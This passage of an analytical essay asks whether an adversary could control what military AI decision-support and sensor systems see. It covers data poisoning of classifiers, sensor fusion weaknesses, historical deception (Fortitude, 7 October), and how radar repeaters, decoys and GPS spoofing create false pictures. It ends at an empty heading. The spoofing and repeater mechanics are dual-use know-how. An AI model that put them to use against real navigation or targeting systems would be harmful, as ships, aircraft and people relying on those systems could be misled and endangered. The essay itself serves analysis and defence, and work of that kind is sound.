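# Can an Adversary Control What a Military AI System Sees? Cyber and Electronic Deception and the "Matrix" Scenario

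## What would it mean to control what a military AI system sees?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence mainly to handle far more material than any staff can read. Software sorts data from satellites, radars, drones, radio receivers and informants, picks out likely targets and, in some weapons, carries out the attack. Such a system "sees" only the data that reach it, so an enemy who can alter those data can change what the system does without damaging it, and perhaps without anyone noticing.

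Adversaries usually do this on a small scale, with a dummy tank or a false radio call. In the extreme case, an adversary controls enough of the inputs that the whole picture a force acts on is coherent but false. This is called the Matrix scenario, after the 1999 film *The Matrix*, in which an AI has built a fake reality for human beings.

The idea behind the "Matrix" scenario is older than its name. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) opens with a scene from the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a professor tells officers at NORAD, the command that watches North American airspace, that the missiles on their screens are not real. In the mid-1990s, *The Implications of Virtual Deception*, an essay by a US Air Force lieutenant named Pasanen, defined the idea in military terms. An attacker uses networks to tamper with the live information inside an enemy's sensors, so that the enemy behaves in a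 way the attacker chose beforehand. The false picture is therefore a means of producing a particular decision. Soviet theorists called this "reflexive control", in which one side feeds its opponent information that leads him to the decision it wants while he thinks the decision is his own.

### Which systems act on the picture

The harm a false input can do depends on what acts on it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on such weapons, described an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast that navies have had for decades. US warships have an automated mode for air and missile defence. The crew switches it on when missiles may arrive from several directions faster than people can respond, and the system then detects the missiles and shoots them down by itself. In that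 mode, a false missile track could trigger a launch without anyone approving it.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected, though software may find or track them. A GPS-guided bomb is one example, because a person chooses the aim point and the bomb steers itself there. A false GPS signal can make it miss. False intelligence about the aim point is worse, because the bomb then accurately hits the wrong target.

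Decision-support systems analyse information and recommend actions to people, who make the decisions. The best known is the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco and Bresnick, 2026) reports that the US military uses Maven for many tasks, including targeting decisions in this year's conflict with Iran, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own decision-support systems. A podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, calls the Iran campaign the United States' first full-scale AI war, but notes that key details remain hidden, including which decisions the software automates and how well it performs. Outsiders can therefore judge only how systems like Maven, rather than Maven itself, would cope with false data.

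A human who makes the final decision can still be misled by false inputs. Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, calls it almost a cliché that the US military's AI platforms are only as good as their inputs. The same is true of the officer who reads their output, who can correct a false recommendation only with knowledge from another source. Scharre expects commanders to have fewer such sources. He told 80,000 Hours that over the next fifteen to twenty years AI will increasingly synthesise intelligence reports before commanders read them, and he named enemy manipulation as one of the resulting weaknesses.

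### One ship, from sensor to missile

An invented case makes it easier to follow the data. A garrison holds one shore of a narrow strait, and a hostile state holds the other. The garrison has five sources:

- a coastal radar, which sweeps the water every few seconds;
- radar satellites, whose images show ships through cloud and darkness, and which pass over a few times a day;
- receivers on a hill, which pick up the neighbour's radio traffic;
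- AIS, the Automatic Identification System, by which ships broadcast their own identity and position;
- reports that analysts in the capital write from informants' accounts, port records and newspapers, and that a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, boils down to a page.

A decision-support system merges these inputs into a battlespace picture, the force's combined account of who and what is where. It then advises the commander to do nothing, send a patrol boat or fire anti-ship missiles.

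Now a landing ship leaves the far shore. The coastal radar sends out a pulse and measures what comes back. Anyone on the water can interfere with this measurement without touching the garrison's equipment, because the antenna picks up any energy of the right kind that reaches it. A metal reflector on a raft produces an echo, and a transmitter can imitate one. The radar's computer then discards the echoes of waves and rain and keeps those that move like ships. An intruder in that computer could make it discard the landing ship's echo too.

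The next step is sensor fusion, which combines several sources into one estimate. The software pairs the radar echo with an AIS broadcast from the same spot and treats the two as a single track. If the landing ship broadcasts a freighter's identity, the software attaches that identity to the ship's radar echo, even though all the equipment is working as designed. Next, a classification model trained on thousands of labelled pictures labels the satellite image "freighter" or "landing ship", usually with a score. The label may be wrong because someone tampered with the training pictures months earlier, or because the crew has recently changed the look of the deck.

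Assessment is the step of judging whether all the tracks together mean ordinary trade, an exercise or an invasion. The analysts' page matters most here, and bad reports can corrupt it even without an enemy's involvement. Scharre recounts that in the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack from signs such as the stockpiling of blood. The KGB judged its agents by how much information they brought in, so the agents filled the system with bogus reports.

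To make a recommendation, the software compares its assessment with the garrison's records of ammunition and fuel and its list of vessels that nobody may attack. If the list is false, the software can give wrong advice even when its assessment is accurate. Once the commander approves the recommendation, the garrison launches a missile that steers by satellite navigation and a small radar in its nose. The enemy can send false signals to either. Sensors then report the result. If the missile hits a dummy that burns well, the garrison records a sunk ship and plans the next day on that basis.

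Real systems reorder these steps and repeat some of them, but the point where false data enters matters in any order. A false echo at the radar still has to survive comparison with the other four sources. An intruder who inserts a false track after fusion avoids that comparison but has to get into a defended network, while creating a false echo takes only a reflector on a raft.

### Too little, or something false

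Militaries have long distinguished denial from deception. Denial keeps information from a system. Jamming, for example, covers a signal with noise so that the receiver gets nothing useful, a camouflage net hides a truck, and a shell destroys a radar. Deception gives the system false information. Examples include spoofing, which means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, and decoys, which are objects or emitters that pass for real targets.

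The commander on the strait knows he is blind when his radar display fills with static, so he can wake the reserve, but if the display falsely shows a quiet night, he goes to bed without knowing that anything is wrong.

*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, an article in War on the Rocks, argues that hiding alone no longer protects troops who move under so many sensors, and that they must also present the enemy with a false story. It was written by a soldier who served in a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine and now runs a company that develops decoys. A false story can mislead the enemy into settling on a wrong answer, as when a landing ship looks in every respect like a freighter. It can also confuse him with so many possible answers that he cannot tell which contact matters, as when fifty false ships surround a real one.

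Confusing the victim generally takes less effort than misleading him. It requires little knowledge of him, and it wastes his ammunition and his computers' time. But if his screen shows fifty ships where there were three yesterday, he can tell that somebody is interfering. The Matrix scenario requires pure misleading, in which the victim has no reason to suspect anything, so noise anywhere in the system would defeat it.

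### From one false reading to a false world

Deceptions differ in size as well as in kind. In the smallest, a single source gives a false reading, as the landing ship's AIS broadcast did. The remedy is to check a second source.

A more ambitious aim is to create a false local picture, in which several sources agree on something untrue about one place for a limited time. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have practised this at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes an exercise in which the Blue Force believed it had wiped out the Red Force's artillery in a night strike. The Red commander had spread decoy guns over the range, together with what he called "professional stand-ins", imitations of the signatures that units and troops give off. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting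 directed its fire at these fakes, and the firing revealed the positions of its own guns. By the time exercise control called a halt, Blue had lost more than half its fire units.

This is limited evidence because it was an exercise, the explanation comes from the winner, and the account does not describe how good Blue's software was or what other sources it could have checked. Still, it shows the usual scale of such deception, since Red had to falsify only one stretch of desert for one night.

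In a coherent false world, all available sensors, databases and reports are consistent with the same lie for as long as the decision takes. On the strait, all five sources would show weeks of ordinary trade while a fleet loads in the ports opposite. Coda Story, an online magazine, points out that a real attacker might well prefer to hide an attack behind images of peace and quiet than to show imaginary missiles, as in *WarGames*. It cites a 2021 paper in which scientists produced simulated satellite images, known as deepfake geography. Making a false image is a separate task from getting it into the garrison's feed and making the four other sources agree with it.

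Pasanen's essay opens with a story about a deception that is nearly complete. In an imagined 2025, two American fighter pilots detect a vessel under cloud, and their instruments identify it as a fifty-foot catamaran. They fly down to look and find three cruisers, whose crews have hacked the aircraft's imaging system. The hackers could not falsify what the pilots saw with their own eyes, so the pilots discover the deception as soon as they see the ships, but by then they are already in range.

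### What the adversary would need

To create a coherent false world, an adversary needs access, knowledge of the system, coverage, consistency, timing and feedback. Smaller deceptions can often work without several of these.

Access means a way to put information into each source. The five sources on the strait differ greatly in how easily an adversary can do this. AIS and the coastal radar receive signals from the open air, and newspapers print what people tell them. The satellite images travel through a military network, so the adversary must either break into it or arrange the scene being photographed so that an accurate image misleads. Pasanen similarly listed open sources, imagery, intercepted signals and human reports as sources that virtual deception would have to corrupt, through direct or indirect attacks on the systems that carry them.

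The adversary also has to know the system well enough to predict how it will interpret a given input. The Forge, an Australian defence journal, argues that the way developers build these systems can help an adversary do this. There is no data from future wars, so much of the training material for a network of sensors has to come from simulation, and the resulting algorithms reflect the beliefs, culture and biases of their designers. An enemy who understands those designers can guess where the software is weak. The journal recommends that Australian forces use such weaknesses to create friction in an opponent's network. That aim is modest, and I think rightly so, because it takes much less knowledge to cause errors in a system than to control it.

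Coverage is the requirement that grows fastest. The adversary has to falsify every source that could expose the deception, including those he doesn't know about, such as a fisherman with a telephone, an allied submarine, or a commercial satellite that the garrison started renting last week. A single accurate source may not be enough to disprove the false picture, but it can give the garrison a reason to question it.

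The false data must also be consistent across sources and over time. Five sources make ten pairs, and software can in principle compare every pair. If a false freighter travels at twelve knots, then after half an hour the radar, its AIS broadcasts and any satellite image that captures it must all show it six nautical miles further on. Radio traffic and port records should also mention a ship with the name it broadcasts.

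The adversary has to deceive each source whenever it collects data, every few seconds for the radar and a few times a day for the satellite, and maintain the false picture until the victim has acted or missed his chance. Faster targeting is shortening that period. Scharre says that the US Army now needs hours to turn intelligence such as a satellite image into targeting information for its artillery, and that this may shrink to minutes. That would help the adversary, because a deception that once had to last for hours may only have to last for minutes, with less time for contradicting evidence to arrive.

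Finally, the adversary needs feedback, some sign that the victim believes the deception. The Pokrovsk soldier describes a case from 5 January 2025. His side did not know who held a certain trench, so he pretended over the radio to be in it and asked for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker, apparently with a prisoner, to check. Their reaction showed that the Russians held the trench, were listening, and believed the call enough to act on it. The soldier was watching people react. He proposes that such tricks would also affect automated classifiers, but he has not observed this. Feedback from software may well be harder to get, because a system can mark a track as doubtful without doing anything the adversary can see.

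An influential study quoted in a War on the Rocks article argues that deceivers should have the upper hand because they know the truth and can assume that the other side is eagerly looking for signs of it. This raises the question, also posed in the article, of why deception does not already dominate war. The six demands may be part of the answer. A deceiver who knows the truth can tell a single lie, but to maintain a false world he must also know what the victim's sources are, what they reported this morning and how the victim's software interpreted those reports. The victim has the advantage on those points. Some deceptions have still come close to maintaining a false world, most famously the Allied one before the Normandy landings of 1944.

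### Who is preparing for it

Defense One reports that Chinese military writers divide "counter-AI warfare" into attacks on an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power. To attack data, they propose using junk and corrupted examples, as well as coatings and emitters that give one vehicle the radar, heat and visual profile of another, and even its engine vibration. They propose attacking algorithms with inputs that exploit a model's weak spots, and computing power with strikes on data centres and floods of electromagnetic noise. The newspaper *PLA Daily* argued that the surest way to "break intelligence" is to attack all three at once.

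Chinese forces already train with some forms of deception, and Chinese companies advertise equipment for it. In August 2023 a Chinese air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets in its drills so that pilots had to tell them apart. One Chinese company advertises inflatable, full-size radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, and another lists equipment that generates false radar targets. *PLA Daily* has also warned China's own commanders against depending on AI, and recommends deception scenarios in which officers practise overruling bad advice from a machine.

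Only part of the Chinese programme could help meet the six demands. Imitating signatures could help create a false world. Noise and strikes on data centres are forms of denial, and they would ruin that false world, because an opponent who has just lost a data centre is unlikely to trust the data he still receives. Attacking all three targets at once is therefore more likely to break an enemy's AI than to steer it.

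The US Army also plans to deceive enemy sensors while relying more heavily on its own. It released a guide, "How The Army Fights", on 7 October 2026. Under the guide, operations begin by disrupting the enemy's command, communications and sensors, which is mostly denial, and the ground troops who follow need to be skilled at camouflage and deception, according to Military Times' *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (2026). The guide also calls for AI to process data from many kinds of sensor and shorten the time between detecting a target and firing on it, according to The Vanguard USA's *How the Army Fights says homeland is no longer a sanctuary* (2026).

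Five days later Colonel Timothy Price, who commands the 2nd Cavalry Regiment in Germany, explained at the Army's main trade meeting in Washington how a brigade might do it. Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, concluded from his remarks that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed machines. To get through a minefield under enemy observation, Price would fly cheap drones into the enemy's security area so that the enemy switches on its radars and jammers and reveals where they are. Ground robots with decoy emitters would then replace the traditional smoke, suggesting a breach at one point while the regiment prepares the real one elsewhere. The Vanguard USA's *Army 2nd Cavalry plans drone decoys to fool enemy sensors* notes that these are concepts, with no new programme or named decoy behind them, and that baiting air defences is an old trick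 which cheap drones and faster networks have made more useful. The plan would create a false local picture that has to last only until the real breach is open.

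## What made the most complete deceptions of the past work?

In 1944, Britain and the United States had to mislead the German High Command about where the main Allied invasion would land, and keep it misled for weeks after the Normandy landings had begun. A fake breach in a minefield, by comparison, has to convince one enemy unit for an hour or so. The northern half of their plan, Operation Fortitude, threatened Norway. The more important southern half, Fortitude South, was designed to convince the Germans that the main invasion would cross the narrowest part of the Channel to the Pas de Calais, and that any landing in Normandy was a diversion.

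### An army made of letters

The threat to Calais came from the First US Army Group, which supposedly stood ready in Kent and Essex under General George Patton. MI5's *Agent GARBO*, the British domestic security service's account of its most famous agent, puts the group at eleven non-existent divisions, or 150,000 men. The planners mixed real units into it, according to Helland's *Cover and Deception*, an article the US National Security Agency later declassified.

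The Germans learned of this army mainly from their own spies. According to Andrew's *MI5 in World War II*, MI5 turned 120 wartime German agents into double agents. The Twenty Committee, named for the double cross in the Roman numeral XX, coordinated the information they sent to Germany. Its chairman, J. C. Masterman, later claimed that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

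Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom MI5 called GARBO, began sending the Germans false reports on England from a library in Lisbon before the British would hire him. He and his case officer, Tomás Harris, later invented 27 sub-agents and wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words. Much of the effort went into earning the Germans' trust. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, GARBO sent a true report of a convoy leaving the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage, in a letter postmarked before the landings but timed to arrive too late to be useful. The Germans apologised for the delay and called his reports magnificent. He tried this again on D-Day with a warning scheduled for 3 a.m., but the German radio operator was not listening, and GARBO complained bitterly to the Germans about the negligence.

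By then the Germans were telling him what they wanted to know, which revealed what they already suspected. MI5 and the other deceivers answered with small details. An agent would mention a shoulder badge or the marking on a lorry, and German analysts would infer an army from many such reports. Because the analysts had reached the conclusion themselves, they had less reason to doubt it.

### What the Germans could not check

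Controlling the spies would have achieved little if the Germans had been able to see Kent for themselves, but by 1944 their reconnaissance aircraft rarely got over England, and they had no agents there outside British control. The planners therefore skipped most of the dummy tanks of popular legend, though they did moor dummy landing craft made of wood and canvas, many of which the wind flipped over. *Strategic Deception* (Donovan, 2002) describes how British fighters off Scotland occasionally let a high-flying German aircraft through to photograph the ships gathered for the Norwegian half of the plan.

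Accounts differ on how much the other channels added. Donovan, a US Marine officer, argues that the Germans could have dismissed a single source but found the story hard to refute when their best agents, radio interception service and air photographs all agreed. Roger Hesketh, who served on the deception staff and wrote its internal history, found no evidence that the fake radio traffic or the visual displays had contributed anything, and the Germans may not have been monitoring that traffic. If Hesketh is right, the most complete deception of the war relied on one controlled source and on the Germans having almost no others. Such a deception takes much less work than forging many sources and keeping them consistent.

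The planners still had to think about traces an enemy would expect to find. When the Americans invented five divisions to threaten Japan from Alaska, they designed shoulder patches for them and had the patches published in *National Geographic*. Helland suggests that leaving the patches out might have made the Japanese doubt the whole scheme.

Feedback came from Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers read German ciphers. The deceivers could plant a story and then read what the Germans told one another about it, as English Heritage's *D-Day's Bodyguard* explains. Five days before the landings, the Allies also decrypted a report from the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, whom Hitler had told to expect diversions in several places and then an attack in force across the Strait of Dover. The Allies now had all six things a deceiver needs: access, knowledge of the victim, coverage, consistency,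 timing and feedback. The coverage came largely from air superiority and counter-espionage, which kept the Germans from seeing anything else.

### Seven weeks at Calais

On 8 June the German High Command authorised the 1st SS Panzer Division and the Fifteenth Army, which held the Calais coast, to move to Normandy. Early the next morning GARBO sent a long message saying that Patton's army had not moved and that the decisive attack would come at Calais. The report reached Hitler and the Germans halted the move, according to Thames & Hudson's *GARBO* (2026), an extract from a book by a specialist at Britain's National Archives. Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, also rejected Rommel's proposal to bring divisions from Calais.

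The accounts differ on how long this lasted. MI5 says the Germans kept two armoured and nineteen infantry divisions in the Pas de Calais throughout July and August. Helland dates the first westward move of a Fifteenth Army division to 25 July. Both could be roughly right if most of the army stayed after the first division left, but it is safer to say that the whole force stayed for seven weeks.

It is less certain that the deception kept German troops near Calais. *D-Day Deception* (Barbier, 2009) re-examined the evidence and concluded that the Allies could have succeeded without the deception. According to HistoryNet, Barbier argues that Allied bombing had wrecked French transport so badly that the Fifteenth Army would probably have reached Normandy late anyway, and that the Germans had expected a landing at Calais from the start, so GARBO at best strengthened a belief they already held.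 Four weeks after the landings, MI5 told Churchill that the Germans had stopped or recalled troops on their way to Normandy because they feared an attack on Calais. MI5 was reporting its own success, but orders to stop or recall troops are evidence that this fear changed German decisions, even if the troops would have arrived late anyway.

### What Israel believed about Hamas

Unlike Germany in 1944, which could barely observe England, Israel in 2023 watched Gaza constantly, using cameras along the fence, drones and intercepted calls. On 7 October, fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, broke through the border, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

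Hamas may have misled Israel partly on purpose. Bergman and Kingsley (2023) reported in *How Israel's Feared Security Services Failed to Stop Hamas's Attack*, published in The New York Times, that Hamas operatives had talked on channels Israel monitored as if they wanted to avoid another war. Israeli intelligence was then examining whether they had staged those calls. The same month, Reuters quoted a source close to Hamas who said the group had spent months giving the impression that it did not want a fight. Hamas had also stayed out when Islamic Jihad, a smaller group in Gaza, fought Israel in August 2022 and May 2023. This evidence is not conclusive. A source close to Hamas has a motive to present luck as planning, and staying out of those fights would have preserved Hamas's forces whether or not it misled Israel.

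The misjudgement is better documented. *Israel Knew Hamas's Attack Plan More Than a Year Ago* (Bergman and Goldman, 2023) reported that Israeli officials had obtained a Hamas battle plan of about forty pages and judged it beyond the group's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely resembled the plan, but a colonel dismissed the warning. The Israeli military, in an inquiry published in February 2025, blamed a long-held assumption that Hamas did not want a full-scale war. Planners had expected, at worst, a ground attack through up to eight points on the border, but Hamas had prepared more than sixty routes. In the last hours, Israeli intelligence noticed Hamas fighters switching their phones to Israeli networks, but did not conclude that an attack was coming.

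Measured against the six requirements, Hamas had access to channels that Israel trusted and knew what Israel expected. It could also see signs that the expectation held, since Israel kept giving Gazans permits to work in Israel. It also chose when to attack. But it fell far short on coverage and consistency, because Israeli intelligence received information about the plan, the exercise and the phones. The picture became consistent only because Israeli officers explained away the parts that did not fit. A deceiver can apparently leave several true sources untouched if the victim is confident enough.

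### Easier to confirm than to create

Both cases fit the best-known finding of deception research, "Magruder's principle", which holds that it is generally easier to keep an opponent in a belief he already has than to change his mind with invented evidence. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025), a study of lessons from Ukraine, traces this finding to a set of maxims from a 1981 CIA research project. The principle is named after a Confederate general who used tricks to make a small force look large in 1862. NATO doctrine now also advises reinforcing what an opponent already believes.

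Barton Whaley, an American scholar who gathered historical cases of surprise for a 1969 study, complained that armies practised deception too irregularly for it to become part of their doctrine. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), the CIA veteran Richards Heuer examined why deception works on the mind. He described an experiment in which people watched a blurred picture slowly come into focus. Those who started with a very blurred version needed a sharper image to recognise it than those who started with a clearer one, because their early guesses interfered. Intelligence analysts are in much the same position, since they follow a situation from its first vague hints.

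Suspecting everything does not solve this problem, because it can lead a target to reject true information. During the war Anthony Blunt, a Soviet spy inside MI5, sent Moscow so much good material that it seemed too good to be true. In 1943 Soviet intelligence decided that he and the other Cambridge spies must be part of a British deception, and according to Andrew it did not accept their reports as genuine until a few months before D-Day.

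What would be the equivalent of a belief in a trained model? The nearest thing is probably the base rate, how often each outcome occurred in the data from which the model learned. A model that estimates probabilities well should combine new evidence with that rate roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if an invasion were coming than if it were not. Suppose the garrison's software on the strait starts with a 1 per cent chance of invasion, or odds of 1 to 99. A satellite image then shows a pattern of ship loading that is ten times more likely before an invasion than in ordinary trade. The odds rise to 10 to 99, or about 9 per cent, so an alarm set at 50 per cent would not sound. If the software had started at even odds, the same image would have raised the chance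 to 91 per cent.

The asymmetry behind Magruder's principle therefore appears in software too, without any psychology. An enemy can keep the garrison calm just by holding the combined evidence below a ratio of 99, but has to manufacture enough evidence to exceed that ratio to cause a false alarm. The Forge gives a military example. If Australia learned that an opponent's software treats a sudden rise in daily transport flights as a sign of attack, it could prepare an operation while keeping flights below the level that triggers a warning.

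The comparison with human belief fails in a few places. Heuer's viewers gave new evidence less weight than it deserved, while software can give each item its full weight every time. But a person has to check whether a base rate learned in peacetime, or from a simulation, still applies, because the model cannot. The Forge expects a system that keeps learning from live data to correct itself after its first mistakes in a war, so the deceiver's advantage would be short compared with the seven weeks it lasted at Calais. However, a system that keeps adjusting to what it sees can also come to treat an enemy's preparations as normal if they are gradual enough.

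The deceiver also has to find out what the target believes. Bletchley Park could learn what the Germans believed by reading their messages. The equivalent in a model is its base rates and thresholds, which may not appear in any message, so an enemy would have to steal the model or build a good enough imitation of it.

### Does AI favour the deceiver?

If one controlled source and a few blind spots were enough in 1944, AI might make deception easier still. The RAND researchers Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal argued in 2019 that it will. They think armies have used deception less than its advantages would suggest because planners improvised it, and because every soldier or lorry used for a ruse is unavailable for fighting. AI would let planners work systematically, they argue, through "fog of war machines".

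Their main reason is that the hiding force has better data. It can record its own tanks, radios and habits as thoroughly as it likes and train software on the results, while its opponent has to learn from noisy, incomplete and possibly false observations. At the time, the leading way to generate fakes was to train two programs against each other, one producing fakes and the other trying to spot them, so that both improved. Geist and Blumenthal expected the method to work for sensor signatures as well as faces. Software that detects fakes needs genuine examples for comparison, so the hiding force can also add the marks of fakery to its own real signals, so that the enemy no longer knows what a genuine one looks like.

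They also doubted the other side's software. Sensor fusion across many sources and targets relies on approximations and built-in assumptions. In 2019, it worked fairly well in quiet conditions but deteriorated rapidly in clutter, which a deceiver can create.

The opposing view is older and has persisted despite several disappointments. Admiral Bill Owens predicted around 2000 that American commanders would soon see everything of military significance in a combat zone, and the RAND essay quotes a *Foreign Affairs* article from the same period as the essay, which argues that a world turning into "one giant sensor" will leave almost nowhere to hide. The argument is more persuasive when it rests on how many sensors there are and who owns them, rather than on their quality. Ryan and Singer describe cheap small satellites, drones that film crops and traffic, and acoustic and seismic instruments,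 and note that anyone can buy or download much of the data. They conclude that nearly every state or armed group now has access to the means to see through a deception. One of the CIA maxims likewise holds that deception gets harder as the victim gains channels of information, but it adds that each channel the deceiver controls makes the lie more believable.

Fortitude South would probably fail today. Commercial satellites would pass over Kent every day, and it would be hard to explain why 150,000 men had left no tents, vehicles or rubbish. The Allies could not keep those pictures from Germany without attacking satellites or networks that belong to companies and neutral countries, and Germany would notice such an attack. They would have to build a fake army detailed enough to look real in the pictures, and its cost would begin to approach that of a real one.

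Evidence from the war in Ukraine supports both sides. Before its 2024 offensive into Russia's Kursk region, Ukraine encouraged both Russia and its own allies to keep believing that it could not attack on a large scale, which Ryan and Singer count as an example of Magruder's principle. The deception succeeded even though drones and satellites were in wide use. But Ukraine was hiding an intention and playing down real forces, which is much easier than sustaining an imaginary army. Ryan and Singer leave the question unsettled. They repeat the argument that AI may help those who hide, but they also expect AI to become essential for detecting deception, because no staff could search so much data unaided. They think this makes the detection software a target too.

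Much of the disagreement is about which sensors a deceiver can reach. Geist and Blumenthal's case is strongest when the victim depends on a few channels that pick up whatever the enemy transmits or displays, while the case for transparency is strongest when many sensors work by different physical means and belong to people the deceiver doesn't know about. Even then, a deception can survive if people disbelieve the sensor that contradicts it, as the Israeli officers who noticed the phones did on 6 October 2023.

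## Can electronic signals give radars and navigation a false picture?

Germany could rarely observe Kent in 1944, but a modern force watches its surroundings constantly, and does much of this by timing radio waves. A radar measures an aircraft's distance by timing an echo, and a satellite-navigation receiver works out its own position by timing signals from satellites. Anyone who sends a matching signal slightly late can therefore change the distance the equipment calculates. Researchers have steered a drone and a yacht off course this way. Most of the interference that ships encounter is much cruder, and crews can often tell something is wrong because their instruments show the ship at an airport.

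### A target made of delay

A radar sends out a short pulse, and part of it bounces off an aircraft and comes back. Radio waves travel at about 300,000,000 metres per second, so the delay gives the distance:

distance = speed of light × delay / 2

The division by two accounts for the pulse traveling out and back. An echo from an aircraft 30 km away arrives after 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

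Now suppose the aircraft carries a repeater, a device that picks up the pulse, waits and sends it back. The radar's computer calculates a second target, behind the aircraft, where there is only air. To put it 3 km farther away, the repeater needs an extra delay of

2 × 3,000 m / 300,000,000 m/s = 0.00002 s = 20 microseconds

*Reading — Active Deception*, a U.S. Air Force Academy course text, explains that the simplest repeaters work badly because their replies do not preserve the pulse's exact phase and frequency, so a reasonably good radar can reject them. Modern repeaters use digital radio-frequency memory, which stores the pulse and plays back a faithful copy. The radar then processes the copy just as it would a true echo, according to *Digital Radio Frequency Memory DRFM for ECM applications*, an entry in the online electronic warfare reference EMSOPEDIA. The repeater can also shift the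 copy's frequency, which changes the speed the radar measures. The false distance and speed have to match, because a target that moves 100 metres farther away every second should also show the frequency shift for that speed.

The repeater does not remove the aircraft's own echo, but a radar that tracks a single target can still lose it because it examines only a brief interval around the time the next echo should arrive. If a stronger copy first coincides with the echo and then arrives a little later each time, the interval moves with the copy until it no longer includes the aircraft's echo. A search radar, which displays everything in range, would still show the aircraft with a false one near it. To make the aircraft vanish from that display, an attacker needs noise, a stealthy airframe or access to the radar's computer. Electronic deception thus adds targets to a battlespace picture more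 easily than it removes them, which is a serious limitation for anyone trying to hide an invasion fleet.

A second radar in another place makes the trick harder still. Radars find direction from where the antenna points, so the false target normally lies on the straight line from the radar through the repeater. Suppose the aircraft carrying the repeater is 30 km due north of one radar, and a second radar is 40 km east of the first and therefore 50 km from the aircraft. With the same 20 microseconds of delay, the first radar shows the false target 33 km to the north, and the second shows it 53 km away along its own line. These points are about 2.7 km apart, whereas a real aircraft would appear at one point, within measurement error. Choosing a different delay for each radar doesn't help, because the two lines cross only at the repeater. The attacker would need several repeaters in different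 places, or signals strong enough to enter the antennas from the side.

This check works only if the radars share their data and agree closely on the time and their own positions, both of which they may well get from satellite navigation. It also becomes harder with dozens of false targets to pair up.

### Copying a whole aircraft

An attacker can avoid the geometry problem by flying the repeater to where he wants the false target to appear. The Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, or MALD, made by the American company Raytheon, is a small jet-powered missile built for this. After an aircraft releases it, it flies a planned route that every radar will measure correctly. The original version, first flown in January 1999, could follow up to 256 waypoints, and the pilot could change the route until just before launch, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*.

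The false information is about what is flying there. A metal reflector could make a small missile's echo stronger, but the echo would be too steady to pass for a bomber's. The patent *Radio frequency signature augmentation system* lists how a bomber's echo varies. It flickers, spreads out in time and shows the effects of the engines, and its apparent source wanders. All of these effects depend on the radar's viewing angle.

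MALD's own electronics are secret, but BGR's *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets* uses a Boeing patent to explain how such decoys work. To imitate size, such a decoy splits each radar pulse and returns the parts at slightly different times. The echo from the tail of a 15-metre fighter arrives a tenth of a microsecond after the echo from its nose, so spreading the reply over a similar interval makes the decoy look longer. The decoy imitates an engine by adding the rapid frequency changes that spinning blades cause in a radar wave. It also keeps varying the strength and polarisation of its reply, as if the wave were bouncing off different parts of a large, turning airframe. Janes, the defence publisher, says that MALD copies how a crewed fighter or bomber flies as well as its radar signature, and that a later version, MALD-J, adds a jammer.

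RTX, Raytheon's parent company, says in an advertisement, *A new day dawns for the MALD® decoy* (2026), that the decoy is meant to draw and absorb the fire of enemy air defences. The company is preparing to restart production. RTX says engineers can also swap the nose section for a jammer or a warhead. If some decoys did carry warheads, a defender who recognised a decoy could not safely ignore it.

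Several radars could still expose a MALD by comparing its echoes, though not its position. A real bomber should return a different echo to each radar, depending on the radar's angle and frequency, so the decoy has to look nose-on to one and side-on to another at the same moment. A good thermal camera might also show a small missile where the radar shows a bomber. How often defenders identify the decoy is not public. RTX, which sells it, calls it "battle-tested".

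A wave of MALDs also alerts the defenders that an attack has begun, so it cannot create the Matrix scenario. The defenders still misjudge the attack's size and direction, and they may waste missiles and switch on radars that they had kept silent. A warship in its automated defence mode could empty its launchers at decoys in minutes.

### How a receiver arrives at the wrong position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time. A receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three such distances would fix its position if its clock were perfect. The clock in a cheap receiver is not, and an error of one microsecond changes every distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats the clock error as a fourth unknown:

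measured distance to a satellite = true distance + speed of light × clock error

With four satellites, a navigation receiver has four equations for four unknowns (its three coordinates and its clock error). Additional satellites provide a check, since their equations should agree with the first four.

If a spoofer delays every signal equally, the receiver calculates the wrong time, but its calculated position doesn't change. To change the position, he has to give each signal its own delay, chosen so that the signals together satisfy the receiver's equations for a single false position. Extra satellites then can't reveal the error, because the spoofer has imitated their signals too.

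Bhatti and Humphreys note in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that civil GPS signals are unencrypted and fully specified in public documents, so a spoofer can imitate them. The real signals are also extremely faint by the time they reach the ground. A crude spoofer overpowers them, which makes the reported position jump, and a crew or a program can notice the jump. In a careful attack, the false signals at first match the real ones at the victim's antenna. The spoofer then makes them slightly stronger, and once the receiver is following them, he gradually moves the reported position away from the true one. The receiver never loses its signal, so nothing on the bridge reports a fault.

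A false position for one ship also puts the vessels it tracks in the wrong place. The ship's radar measures where other vessels are relative to the ship, and software uses the ship's own position to place them on a map. If a patrol boat's receiver is a kilometre out, every radar contact the boat reports is a kilometre out too.

### The drone and the yacht

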